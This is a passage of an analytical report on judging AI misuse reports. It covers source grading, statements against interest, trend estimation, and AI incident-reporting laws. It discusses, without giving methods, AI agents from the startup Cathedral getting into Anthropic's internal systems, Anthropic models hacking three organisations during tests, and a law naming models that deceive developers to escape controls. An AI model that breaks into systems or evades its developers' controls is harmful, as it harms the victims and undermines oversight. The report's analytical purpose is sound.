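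| Reports included | Campaigns attributed to China, Russia or Iran | All campaigns attributed to a state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41 | 57 | 72% |
| Commercial firms only | 35 | 40 | 88% |
| Independent centres only | 6 | 17 | 35% |

The first row may count a campaign twice if both kinds of reporter covered it. Even so, the claim clearly depends on who is reporting. The independent centres also attributed campaigns to Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and other governments that did not appear in the commercial reports. Their 35% is not the true figure either, because it is based on 17 campaigns reported by researchers who were looking for governments that buy spyware.

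In an AI incident database, the editor should first classify each record by the type of reporter who had access to the evidence. A newspaper article based on an AI company's threat report is therefore classified under AI companies. The editor then recalculates the finding without each class of reporter in turn. If the finding barely changes, no single class's interests can explain it. If it no longer holds without the AI companies' reports, the companies may be exaggerating, or they may be the only ones able to see that kind of misuse. The editor can't tell which from this test, and so should look for other evidence and say in print whose reports the finding depends on.

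### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long graded sources without calculating ratios. British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty Code around the start of the Second World War, and NATO forces still use a version of it. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
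|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade for the source and the number grade for the claim are meant to be independent. A careful newspaper that repeats a wild rumour might get B5, and a habitual boaster whose story matches the bank's records might get D1. Grading them separately stops an editor from accepting a weak claim because its source is respected, or rejecting a good one because its source is disreputable.

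The code works less well for interested parties, because a company's reliability varies with the subject. An AI company may deserve a B on what its users typed and a D on what its competitors are doing. An editor can fix this by grading each claim separately. It is also easy to award a 1 by mistake, because five articles that copy one press release look like independent confirmation.

In their guide for the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to judge a source on its independence, closeness to the event, openness about its own sources, factual detail, stability and accessibility. They also rank the documents that can serve as the main source for a new record. Official and company documents that directly establish the event come first, then independent reporting, then specialist or local sources with unique facts, and finally first-hand social media posts.

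The ranking works well for building a record that readers can look up, but it is not a reliable guide to truthfulness, because it puts a company's disclosure about itself in the top group with court filings and regulators' notices. The criteria can also conflict. The AI company is closest to the evidence but least independent, and the guide has no rule for weighing closeness against independence. Stability and accessibility help readers check a claim but don't make it more likely to be true, and a detailed claim can be false, as the 80.83% figure for AI-driven ransomware was.

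| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Admiralty Code | Weak information from a respected source, and good information from a poor one | Interests that vary from claim to claim; copies that look like confirmation |
| AIID criteria | Vague, second-hand or untraceable sources | How much a company's closeness to the evidence makes up for its interest |
| Likelihood ratio | Copied reports, and reporters who would publish either way | Nothing in principle, but its inputs are guesses |

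None of the three methods detects cases that reporters left out. An editor could use the AIID's criteria to choose documents, grade each main claim with the code, and do the arithmetic only for the few claims that a decision depends on.

### Statements against interest

People seldom invent things that damage themselves. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but if the speaker is unavailable to testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

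Suppose an AI company admits that its monitoring missed a fraudster for four months. It might publish this with probability 0.1 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false. The ratio is 10, so the admission would raise a probability of 30% to 81%, much further than the company's boast about the bank did. If the company says nothing, the probability hardly moves, from 30% to 28%, because most companies would keep such a failure quiet anyway. (These figures are also illustrative.)

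A lab that warns its own model is dangerous also advertises the model's abilities and makes itself look responsible, even though the warning sounds like an admission against its own interest. In *Security expert*, Crilly (2026) reported that one specialist called Anthropic's warnings about its AI "pure hype".

Such warnings can nevertheless harm the company that issues them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, but said the concern didn't warrant the government's steps. The government had lifted the restrictions by early July.

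Harm to the speaker makes a warning more credible only if the speaker expected it. If Anthropic did not foresee the order, the order can't add credibility to its earlier warnings. Any lab that issues a similar warning today knows what may follow, so its warning is somewhat closer to a statement against interest. Anthropic had also tightly limited access to Mythos. Turning customers away is more persuasive than issuing a warning, although scarcity can also be good publicity.

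Outside evidence is better than either. More than 100 security specialists and executives asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the signatories use AI models in their work and had reason to play down the danger, so their agreement that the models are good at these tasks is fairly convincing. Their claim that the models are not uniquely good is less so.

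Anthropic came closer to a statement against interest on 30 July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. These were accidents rather than misuse. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The disclosure soon worked against Anthropic, when a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, *Oversight letter to Anthropic regarding security incidents*, called for Congress to investigate the incidents and "Anthropic's culpability".

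Even this admission was partly in Anthropic's interest, because waiting for others to reveal the intrusions would have looked worse. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar accident, so investigators and journalists were likely to ask Anthropic about its own tests, and the three organisations might have traced the intrusions themselves. The claim that a supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet is embarrassing to the company and deserves a high ratio. The claim that the models were skilled enough to break in is partly flattering, so an editor should look for support from the organisations concerned.

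### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that a security startup called Cathedral had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The story relied on a draft of Cathedral's own report. Cathedral had been taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for finding security flaws. The startup said its AI agents had exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

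Both sides had a lot at stake. Anthropic was preparing to go public. Cathedral sells AI-driven security and had raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Its four founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's short-lived cost-cutting body in the US government. One of them, Gavin Kliger, later became the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its falling-out with Anthropic.

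| Point | Cathedral | Anthropic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to internal systems | Yes, through other companies' software | Yes, to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems | Both accept it |
| Model weights, source code and users' conversations | No claim to have reached them | Not reached | No conflict |
| Who found the way in | AI agents | Speaks of researchers | Cathedral alone |
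| Time needed | Under 12 hours | "Several days" | Disputed, but perhaps compatible |
| What Cathedral reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, Slack messages about advanced models | Includes business contacts and basic account records | Each gives its own list |
| Detection | – | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it | Anthropic alone |
| Conduct | Kept access to data to a minimum | Broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it did | Disputed |
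| Importance | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Overstated | A matter of judgement |

The intrusion is well established, because the victim confirmed it despite having strong reasons not to. Anthropic denies that Cathedral reached the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. That denial also has better support than most, because Cathedral would have gained a great deal from announcing that it had reached them and made no such claim.

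The two accounts of the timing may both be right. Anthropic said that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral may have counted its "under 12 hours" from when it turned to the other companies' products. Anthropic's account of its own defences is also ambiguous. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes its representative as saying "we shut off their access the same day". That could mean the day the monitoring raised an alarm or the day Cathedral reported the flaws, and the difference matters for judging how good the monitoring is.

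The most important claim for an AI incident database is that AI agents did the work, and Cathedral is its only source. On the scale proposed earlier, the use of AI is "probable" at best, because Cathedral ran the agents and nobody else is known to have examined the agents' records. That AI made a difference is only "possible", since human hackers also get in through suppliers' software. It is also unclear whether the case counts as misuse, because Cathedral was testing under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws, even if it broke some of the rules.

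Later coverage added opinions but little evidence. The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His judgement is independent of Cathedral's, but he reviewed only its report, not Anthropic's systems. An unnamed senior Trump administration official was alarmed at how quickly the intrusion had happened, but was relying on Cathedral's 12-hour figure. The official also said that three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral.

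A week after the story, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*). The arrangement suggests that OpenAI thinks the startup is competent. It also shows how quickly such publicity can bring in business, and it gives OpenAI, a direct rival of Anthropic, some interest in Cathedral's reputation.

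The best remaining witnesses are the software suppliers, which neither side has named. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic switched off the affected products until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, so the suppliers could say whether the flaws existed and perhaps when Cathedral used them.

Atherton and McGregor have a rule for cases like this. If a company admits an event but not the wider accusation, the editor should state the event directly and remain cautious about the rest. An entry might read:

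Researchers from the security startup Cathedral gained access to some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' software. Cathedral says its AI agents found the way in within 12 hours. Anthropic confirms the access but says it did not extend to model weights, source code or users' conversations. The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the rules of the test.

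### Does discounting throw away the only evidence?

Some security specialists think this caution does harm. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* concedes that AI companies' threat reports are marketing, but argues that only these companies can see how attackers use their models, and that security teams who dismiss the reports as hype will be unprepared. The argument deserves an answer, even though Forrester, a research and advisory firm, sells guidance on AI security and ends the article by inviting clients to book a session.

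A report from an interested party can still be useful evidence. An editor who gives the AI company's story about the bank a likelihood ratio of 2 raises its probability from 30% to 46%. A ratio of 1, which would leave the probability unchanged, fits only a company that would publish the same story whether or not it was true, and few companies are that careless.

The argument doesn't support taking the reports at face value. When a company is the only witness, its report is more valuable but no more accurate, and the company no longer faces the main risk of exaggerating, which is that somebody else will contradict it. If no other evidence exists, the best available answer may be a probability of 46%. Editors and policymakers find such figures uncomfortable and tend to round them to "confirmed" or "hype".

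Forrester suggests that heads of security use the AI companies' disclosures as "ammo" to get more budget. The people who pass a report on to a board or a minister may therefore also gain from it, and they have no more reason than the company to mention its weak points.

A more serious worry is that companies will stop publishing if editors mark down everything they say. An editor can reduce this risk by basing a report's weight on what the company discloses rather than on what kind of company it is. A report with server addresses, a victim willing to confirm the attack and a frank account of what the company missed should get more weight than a bare announcement. Companies then have a reason to publish more detail.

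### A disclosure form for reporters

An incident database's submission form could ask a few questions about the submitter's interests. Disclosure alone does not correct a bias, though. The paper on AI-driven ransomware listed its authors' links to a security vendor on the title page, and many people repeated its figure anyway. So the form should also ask about evidence and omissions. The right-hand column shows the form filled in for Cathedral from public reports.

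| Question | Cathedral |
|---|---|
| Who are you, and who pays you? | A security startup with $160 million from investors and, reportedly, contracts with three federal agencies |
| What do you sell that this report could help to sell? | AI-driven security services |
| Do you have a dispute or a business tie with anyone you name, or with their rivals? | A founder's reported part in the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic; since November, work for OpenAI |
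| Which claims rest on evidence that you hold yourself? | The entry, the agents' role and the time they took |
| Who else could confirm them? | Anthropic for the entry; the software suppliers for the flaws |
| What did you try that failed? | Attacks on Anthropic's own software, according to Anthropic |
| How many similar cases did you leave out, and why did you choose this one? | Not public |
| Where will you publish corrections? | Not public |

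The database should publish the answers beside the entry and show a blank for each unanswered question. Readers can then see what they still need to ask, though a blank doesn't prove that the reporter is hiding something.

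## Estimating trends from biased reports

Even if every entry in a database is true, the yearly totals can mislead readers about whether misuse is growing. The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harms somebody finds and reports. That share rises when investigators search harder, and also when publicity prompts more people to report harms, an effect called stimulated reporting.

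Here are two years of invented figures for a voice-cloning product.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million |
| Frauds per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Frauds | 100 | 150 |
| Share of frauds that somebody reports | 30% | 40% |
| Reports | 30 | 60 |

Reports doubled, yet the share of uses that were fraudulent fell by half, perhaps because the maker started checking its customers' identities. The number of frauds still rose by half because people used the product three times as much. A regulator judging whether the maker's safeguards work should look at frauds per million uses, while a police force deciding how many officers it needs should look at total frauds.

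In this example, the number of uses is the exposure, or the number of opportunities for harm. Mengesha and colleagues found the same pattern in real figures on self-driving vehicles in the United States. Crashes that companies had to report to the regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

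The researchers extrapolated the 2025 mileage from Waymo's figures and the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. The 68% estimate gives the fewest miles and would put the rate at about 7.5, still well below the 2024 rate.

### A precise question and two estimates

The method behind the crash figures starts with a question in a fixed form: among members of a given group who meet a given opportunity for harm, how many suffer a specific event in a set period? For calls like the father's, the question could be "Among American households that receive a call in a cloned voice, how many lose money per calendar year?" To word the question this way, an analyst has to decide, for instance, whether to count a family that almost paid.

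The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers.

| Tier | Basis of the estimate | Example from their cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Self-driving crashes that companies must report |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources | Miles that self-driving vehicles covered |
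| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, if experts can supply a range |
| 4 | None; the analyst abstains | AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms |

An analyst should abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Confidence in the final answer can't exceed confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

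Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per exposure. For the crashes, this is 1.9/3.3, or about 0.58. The researchers call a trend "mitigating" when exposure grows but harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" when both grow. If exposure shrinks, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls.

The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 1.5 means the true value very probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. A program draws many random values from these ranges and calculates how strongly they support each label, counting changes of less than about 5% as flat.

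The crash data scored 91% for "mitigating". The researchers' case on chatbots and self-harm scored only 59% for the same label and 32% for "unclassifiable", because its estimates were rougher. These percentages are less exact than they look, because the uncertainty factors are the analyst's own judgements.

### Attacks on large financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to misuse. They asked how many of the financial firms targeted in AI-assisted attacks suffered a data breach as a result, counting only firms with at least 1,000 employees. They compared the year starting in November 2023 with the following year.

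The incident databases had very few matching entries. The AIID had one for the first year and two for the second, and the researchers' software does not report a trend when either year has fewer than three. The AIM had three for the first year and four for the second.

The best source was the annual breach report by Verizon, an American telecoms company. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), or DBIR, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. This edition and the previous one gave these figures for breaches in finance and insurance.

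| Size of the firm | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 927 | 1,300 |
| At least 1,000 employees | 117 | 50 |
| Unknown | 648 | 892 |

Breaches across the sector rose by 40%, while breaches at large firms appeared to fall by more than half. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to changes in who contributes data. Since the victim's size is unknown in about 70% of the breaches, a few dozen large firms recorded without a size could account for the whole fall.

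They also had no figure for how many breaches involved AI. They counted any use of AI by an attacker, and assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve some. That may be right, but if every attack counts as AI-enabled, the number of AI-enabled breaches is just the total number of breaches, which doesn't measure what AI changed.

The exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include attacks that failed. Of the incidents at large firms in Verizon's data, 87% in the first year and 96% in the second were confirmed breaches. Attackers don't succeed that often, so banks probably deal with failed attacks themselves and never tell Verizon's contributors. The researchers could roughly estimate that there are 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms in the world, but that number doesn't show how often they are attacked.

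They therefore left the trend unclassified, although they thought both attacks and attackers' use of AI had probably increased. In doing so, they identified what data to collect: the victim's size, any evidence of AI use, and the number of failed attacks. Financial regulators may already hold some of this data, because banks must report breaches to them.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

An AI company can see attackers' use of its own model directly, so its records might fill part of the gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study leaves out banned accounts whose activity was not detailed enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and does not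 give their number.

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", which means getting from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. These percentages describe what banned users asked Claude to do and don't measure what share of all attacks involves AI-written malware. A hacker who already has good tools for lateral movement also has little reason to ask for help with it.

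The study's main trend is a rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic's shorter version, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), concludes that malicious actors are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous.

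The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, not how much damage it did. Because the points add up, a user who wrote working malware can score well above zero without having attacked anyone. Guru and colleagues chose this design so that Anthropic would notice such users early, and it suits that purpose better than measuring harm.

### What else could raise the risk ratings

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the increase. Changes in selection or scoring could have too. The table below shows how large each of these changes would have to be to raise the medium-risk share from 33% to about 56% by itself, assuming an invented population of 100 medium-risk and 200 low-risk accounts in each half-year.

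| What changed | Size of change needed | How Anthropic could check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: investigators look harder for serious hacking | They find 250 medium-risk accounts instead of 100 | Publish how it found the accounts in each half-year |
| Selection: faster bans leave some accounts with too little activity to analyse | 120 of the 200 low-risk accounts drop out | Score a random sample of all banned accounts |
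| Scoring: new detectors pick up more warning signs per account | Scores rise by about 6 points | Rescore the early accounts with the later detectors |

The 6-point figure is based on a guess that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. But the average score was 46.8, and most accounts were rated low in the first half-year and medium in the second. If many accounts are close to the boundary between low and medium, a small shift in scores moves many of them across it. Smaller changes in detection, selection and scoring could also combine to produce the whole rise.

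There is some reason to suspect the scoring. When Anthropic supplied data for Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, it rated risk using signals such as how many times its detectors had flagged a user. Such a rating goes up when the company adds detectors. The later study uses a new score that still draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers.

The changes in what users asked for give the rise some support. Guru and colleagues found 8.9% more account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid accounts inside a network, and 6.2% more automated data theft. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. One would expect this pattern if attackers were using AI at later stages of their attacks, but also if investigators had become better at spotting those stages. The changes are also small compared with a jump of 22.6 percentage points, and the typical account used 16 techniques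 in both half-years.

A real increase is plausible, but the study can't separate it from changes in Anthropic's own work. A database could safely record that Anthropic rated a larger share of the accounts it studied as medium risk or higher, but it should not record that AI-enabled attacks became 1.7 times as dangerous. The study also states that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but its main evidence is the rising share, which can increase even when the number falls.

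### Verizon's report is not a second source

The study and the AI section of the DBIR, which came out shortly before it, count as one source for what banned users did, so an editor can't use one to confirm the other. The section analyses 793 accounts banned between March 2025 and February 2026, using data Verizon obtained from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues explain in a footnote that they gave Verizon 11 months of data and then added a twelfth for their own study.

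In Verizon's analysis, fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts were high or critical risk under the rating that Anthropic used at the time. If the new score gives similar results, the rise in accounts rated "medium or higher" is almost entirely a rise in medium ones. Verizon also found that 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools already used the typical technique that users asked about. It concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

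Verizon also has independent evidence from breaches that its other contributors investigated. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking in, so if AI made phishing much more effective, one might expect phishing to cause a growing share of breaches. Its share has barely changed in recent years. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be raising phishers' success rate against organisations.

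That is a useful check, but it would miss a rise in successful phishing attacks if AI helped attackers equally with every way of breaking in, because phishing's share would stay the same. The breach data also exclude fraud against individuals, where fluent AI-written messages may matter more.

### How spending on detection raises the count

Suppose 1,000 criminals misuse a company's model every year. With ten investigators, the company catches and bans 200 of them. It then hires ten more investigators and bans 400. Its published count of banned criminals has doubled, although misuse has not increased. For the same reason, the company that spends the most on safety may appear to have the most dangerous product.

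*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, combines four kinds of data into an index of AI incidents and includes this effect in a list of biases.

| Data in the index | Main biases |
|---|---|
| AIID entries | Public attention brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, the media may ignore more incidents |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Better detection finds more violations; several users may report the same item; prevented harms count too |
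| Anthropic's disclosures | Better detection finds more violations; prevented harms count too; some early data are missing |
| Lawsuits | Filings depend on lawyers and legal theories as well as on harm; most of the data are American |

From 2023 to 2025 this index grew about 3.8-fold, while an index of AI use grew about 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by roughly 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation with every combination of one or two data series left out, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions.

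In the remaining version, which used only the two companies' disclosures to measure incidents, the ratio rose sharply. They attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable, since the incident index in that version grew an implausible 146-fold. But growing spending on detection would also raise the ratio. In OpenAI's figures alone, moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while users' messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%.

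Leaving out one series at a time can't reveal a bias that most of the series share, so the 44 falling versions are less reassuring than they seem. Newspapers and courts have limited capacity, so they could hardly have produced 19 times as many AI stories and lawsuits in 2025 as in 2023, even if harm had kept pace with use. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect under-reporting is the main bias in the AIID data.

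The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so the company benefits from evidence that AI is becoming safer per use. But the report calls its result directional rather than definitive, and it lists most of the objections itself. The index also combines accidents with misuse, so it provides little evidence on whether criminals are doing more harm.

### One vendor's deepfake statistic

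Security vendors' growth figures raise the same problems, usually with fewer caveats. CIO Influence, a technology news site, reported that deepfaked selfies increased by 58% in 2025 and that deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts. The figures come from Entrust, which sells identity checks to businesses, such as matching a selfie to an identity document when a customer opens a bank account online.

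The data come from Entrust's own identity checks. Entrust says it processes millions of these a year across 195 countries, and the data run from September 2024 to September 2025. The increase "in 2025" is therefore based partly on data from 2024 and leaves out the last months of 2025.

Entrust counts only the submitted selfies that it recognises as deepfakes. The count therefore excludes fakes that pass as genuine, and it rises when detection improves. A fraudster who tries ten times may also be counted as ten attempts, and these attempts may not have cost anyone money.

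The sample consists of people Entrust's customers wanted to check, so it can't include the father's phone call or a deepfake on social media. It also changes as Entrust gains and loses customers. If several cryptocurrency exchanges signed up in one year, they could bring a lot of attempted fraud with them, and the count would rise even if fraudsters were no more active than the year before.

Growth in Entrust's business could produce the 58% increase without any change in risk. If 10 million checks found 10,000 deepfakes in one year and 15.8 million checks found 15,800 in the next, the number of deepfakes would have risen by 58%, but the rate would still be one in a thousand. To show a usable trend, Entrust would need to publish the number of deepfakes per million checks, for customers present in both years and with the same version of its detector. *The Professionalization of Fraud*, Entrust's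 next report, covers September 2025 to August 2026, and comparing the two reports requires the same precautions.

Other vendors' growth rates don't match the counts published with them. Fortune (2025) repeated an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, with annual growth of nearly 900%. A 16-fold rise over two years averages fourfold a year, an increase of 300%. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* cites the voice security firm Pindrop for a rise in attempts of more than 1,300%, from one a month to seven a day. Seven a day is about 210 a month, a rise of roughly 20,900%. The percentage and the counts may measure different things, but readers can't use either without knowing what each measures.

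The reported trend also depends on the period chosen. The Paypers reported that, according to the vendor iProov, a type of attack on iPhone identity checks rose by 741% in 2025. The rise was 14% in the first half of the year and 1,151% in the second. A headline figure may also be a forecast. The 495% increase in Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) is a vendor's projection.

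### When a biased trend is still informative

A biased source can still show a trend correctly if the bias stays the same. The number of reports equals the number of harmful incidents multiplied by the share that people report. If that share doesn't change, reports and incidents grow at the same rate, however small the share is.

The FBI, for instance, received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of consumer fraud complain to the authorities or a consumer body. If that share held in both years, the number of victims grew from about 1 million to 1.5 million, the same 50% rise as in complaints. But if the share rose to 7.3% in 2025, the number of victims didn't increase. The 4.8% comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017, so we can't use it to tell whether the share rose in 2025.

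A good first test of a rise in reports is to work out how much the share of cases reported would have to grow to explain it, because that share can't exceed 100%. If people already reported 30% of cases, better reporting could at most multiply the count by 3.3. A fivefold rise in reports would then mean that harm had grown by at least half, as long as the reports were true and free of duplicates and general articles. The 77 AIM entries didn't meet that condition, since they came down to three cases.

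An AI company can measure its own reporting share directly. Its staff could open 100 fake criminal accounts every three months, ask for the same kinds of help each time, and count how many the detectors catch. If the detectors catch 40 in spring and 41 in autumn, but bans of real accounts double over the same period, better detection is probably not the reason. The company could also keep last year's detector and run it on this year's traffic. These tests would miss criminals who change their methods to avoid detection, so the fake accounts need to imitate both old and new methods.

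The editor of a public database has no detectors to test, but can compare its entries with a reliable outside count. For example, American companies must report self-driving crashes. If the database held 5% of the reported crashes in both 2024 and 2025, its contributors probably searched about as hard in both years. Their coverage of fraud could still have changed between those years, since journalists may have lost interest in one subject and not the other. A yearly survey that asks randomly chosen households about calls in cloned voices would be a better check for fraud because it doesn't depend on the news, although victims would still have to guess whether a voice was synthetic.

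If nobody has done any of these checks, the editor can still publish the yearly counts, but the chart should not have a trend line. It should mark each date when a major contributor joined, a company changed its detectors, or the database's definitions changed.

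## What governments can require, and how to act on unverified reports

The figures on self-driving crashes are better than any figures on AI misuse, mainly because American companies have to report their crashes. Legislators could create a similar duty to report AI misuse, and some have taken steps towards one. Drug companies have had a reporting duty for decades, but regulators also have other powers that make it work.

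### What drug regulators add to a report

A manufacturer that learns of the woman's blisters must report them by the FDA's deadline and on the FDA's form. The form has separate fields for the patient, the drug and the reaction, so analysts can compare reports from different companies. Inspectors can also visit the manufacturer to check whether the complaints in its files match the reports it sent.

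In 2012, after an inspection in Britain, the European Medicines Agency announced that the drug company Roche had not assessed about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the reports Roche did submit.

A manufacturer that breaks the rules may get a public warning letter or face court action, and the FDA can withdraw its approval of the drug. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a serious risk. Researchers might use insurers' records to compare thousands of patients who took the tablet with similar patients who didn't. Regulators usually want such evidence before they make a lasting decision, though they have withdrawn some drugs on case reports alone when the reaction was severe and hard to explain otherwise.

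| Power | Could it transfer to AI misuse? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Yes, and several laws already set them | Little |
| A standard form | Yes | Agreed names for models, versions and attackers |
| Inspections | Partly | Inspectors who can interpret logs, and rules on how long companies must keep them |
| Penalties for silence | Fines could | A licence that a regulator could withdraw |
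| Follow-up studies | Only with difficulty | Records of attempted attacks, with and without AI |

Follow-up studies are the hardest to transfer because they depend on records that hospitals, pharmacies and insurers keep for their own purposes. Banks and police forces have some records of fraud, but these rarely show whether the fraudster used AI. A government that wanted such studies would first have to pay for new data, such as a yearly household survey on phone calls that use cloned voices.

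### Reporting duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, these developers have had to comply since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Most large developers have signed a Code of Practice that sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

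Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies are therefore unlikely to have to report under Article 73 before then.

In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to *The new frontier*, by the privacy association IAPP. The two laws still differ on the deadline for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, while New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB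 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which sets a 72-hour deadline from 2027 and requires yearly audits from 2028.

Two U.S. House of Representatives bills would create national systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026) would set up a voluntary programme at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) would require some developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

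| Law or bill | Who reports | Trigger | What the report must contain | Who may verify it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or major security breach | Under the Code: chain of events, root cause, corrective measures | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems and, in some cases, the organisations using them | A serious incident involving the system | Findings of the provider's own investigation | National authorities | No duty to publish |
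| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement, whether it involved internal use | The Attorney General, through investigation and lawsuits | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
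| New York, RAISE (from 2027) | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same | A new state office and the Attorney General | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Anyone who wishes to | None; reports are voluntary | For NIST and its partners to work out | Nobody | A national database, with rules on disclosure still to come |
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Dangerous capabilities, evasion of human control, theft of model weights, some near misses | What happened, when the developer found out, suspected attacker, failed safeguards | The Secretary, with inspections and subpoenas | Nothing; the reports are exempt from disclosure |

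Congress may override the state laws. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Most misuse is outside these laws

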